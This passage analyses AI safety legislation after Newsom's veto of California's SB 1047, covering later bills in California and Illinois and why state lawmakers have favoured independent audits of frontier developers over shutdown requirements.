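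He therefore rejected the bill's scope and its basis in evidence, but took no position for or against its audit and shutdown requirements. A law based on how people use AI could still require an audit of, say, a hospital's system. It would be poorly suited to imposing a duty before training starts, when nobody knows who will use the model or what for.

Newsom may also have left some of his reasons out of the veto message. The American Prospect reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to him to press for a veto, though that doesn't show the lobbying worked. After the veto, Newsom proposed a group led by Li to develop new guardrails, according to Fortune (2024).

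Public opinion gave Governor Newsom little reason to sign the bill. In the institute's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign it and 14% wanted a veto, but a third were unsure. 47% said their own state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

### What lawmakers accepted later

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and required less of developers than SB 1047. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* describes a version of the bill that would require developers to publish safety reports and would protect whistleblowers, but without SB 1047's liability for harm. The law did not require annual audits and appears to have left out the shutdown duty too.

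California then considered two measures on AI auditors in 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any audit required by another state law. The bill did not itself require anyone to hire an auditor. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 813 involves safety standards that go well beyond the legal minimum and defines who counts as an AI auditor. Both measures could make a later audit law easier to carry out, because a lack of standards and qualified auditors was one of the main objections in 2024.

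Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI. The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare. SB 1047 would have given them little, since its audits would have begun 15 months after Newsom's decision.

At least one company had also become more comfortable with such laws. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports that an Anthropic representative called the Illinois law "the strongest AI safety bill". In 2024, Anthropic wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, so its praise is consistent with its earlier doubts.

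Descriptions of the Illinois law and the two California measures of 2026 don't mention a shutdown duty either. Another speaker quoted by GBH wanted a government official to be able to block unsafe behaviour, and said none of the state-level bills at the time allowed this. Such official authority to intervene, which SB 1047 had barely provided, is different from a developer's ability to stop its own model.

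American state lawmakers seem to accept audits more easily than shutdown duties. They may think a shutdown duty adds little when a model runs in the developer's own data centre, and the duty can't reach most copies of a model that anyone can download. Their reluctance therefore doesn't necessarily come from fear of shutdown. An audit is useful for the first kind of model, and also for a downloadable one if it happens before release. Lawmakers can also phase audits in, as Illinois did, and a yearly review doesn't put users at risk of losing a service.

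Voters' preferences don't explain the choice, because shutdown was among the most popular parts of SB 1047. Pollsters never asked Californians about the bill's audit requirement separately. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, so not all decision-makers avoid shutdown powers. But the White House Accord of September 2026 followed the American pattern of requiring outside assessments without a shutdown power.
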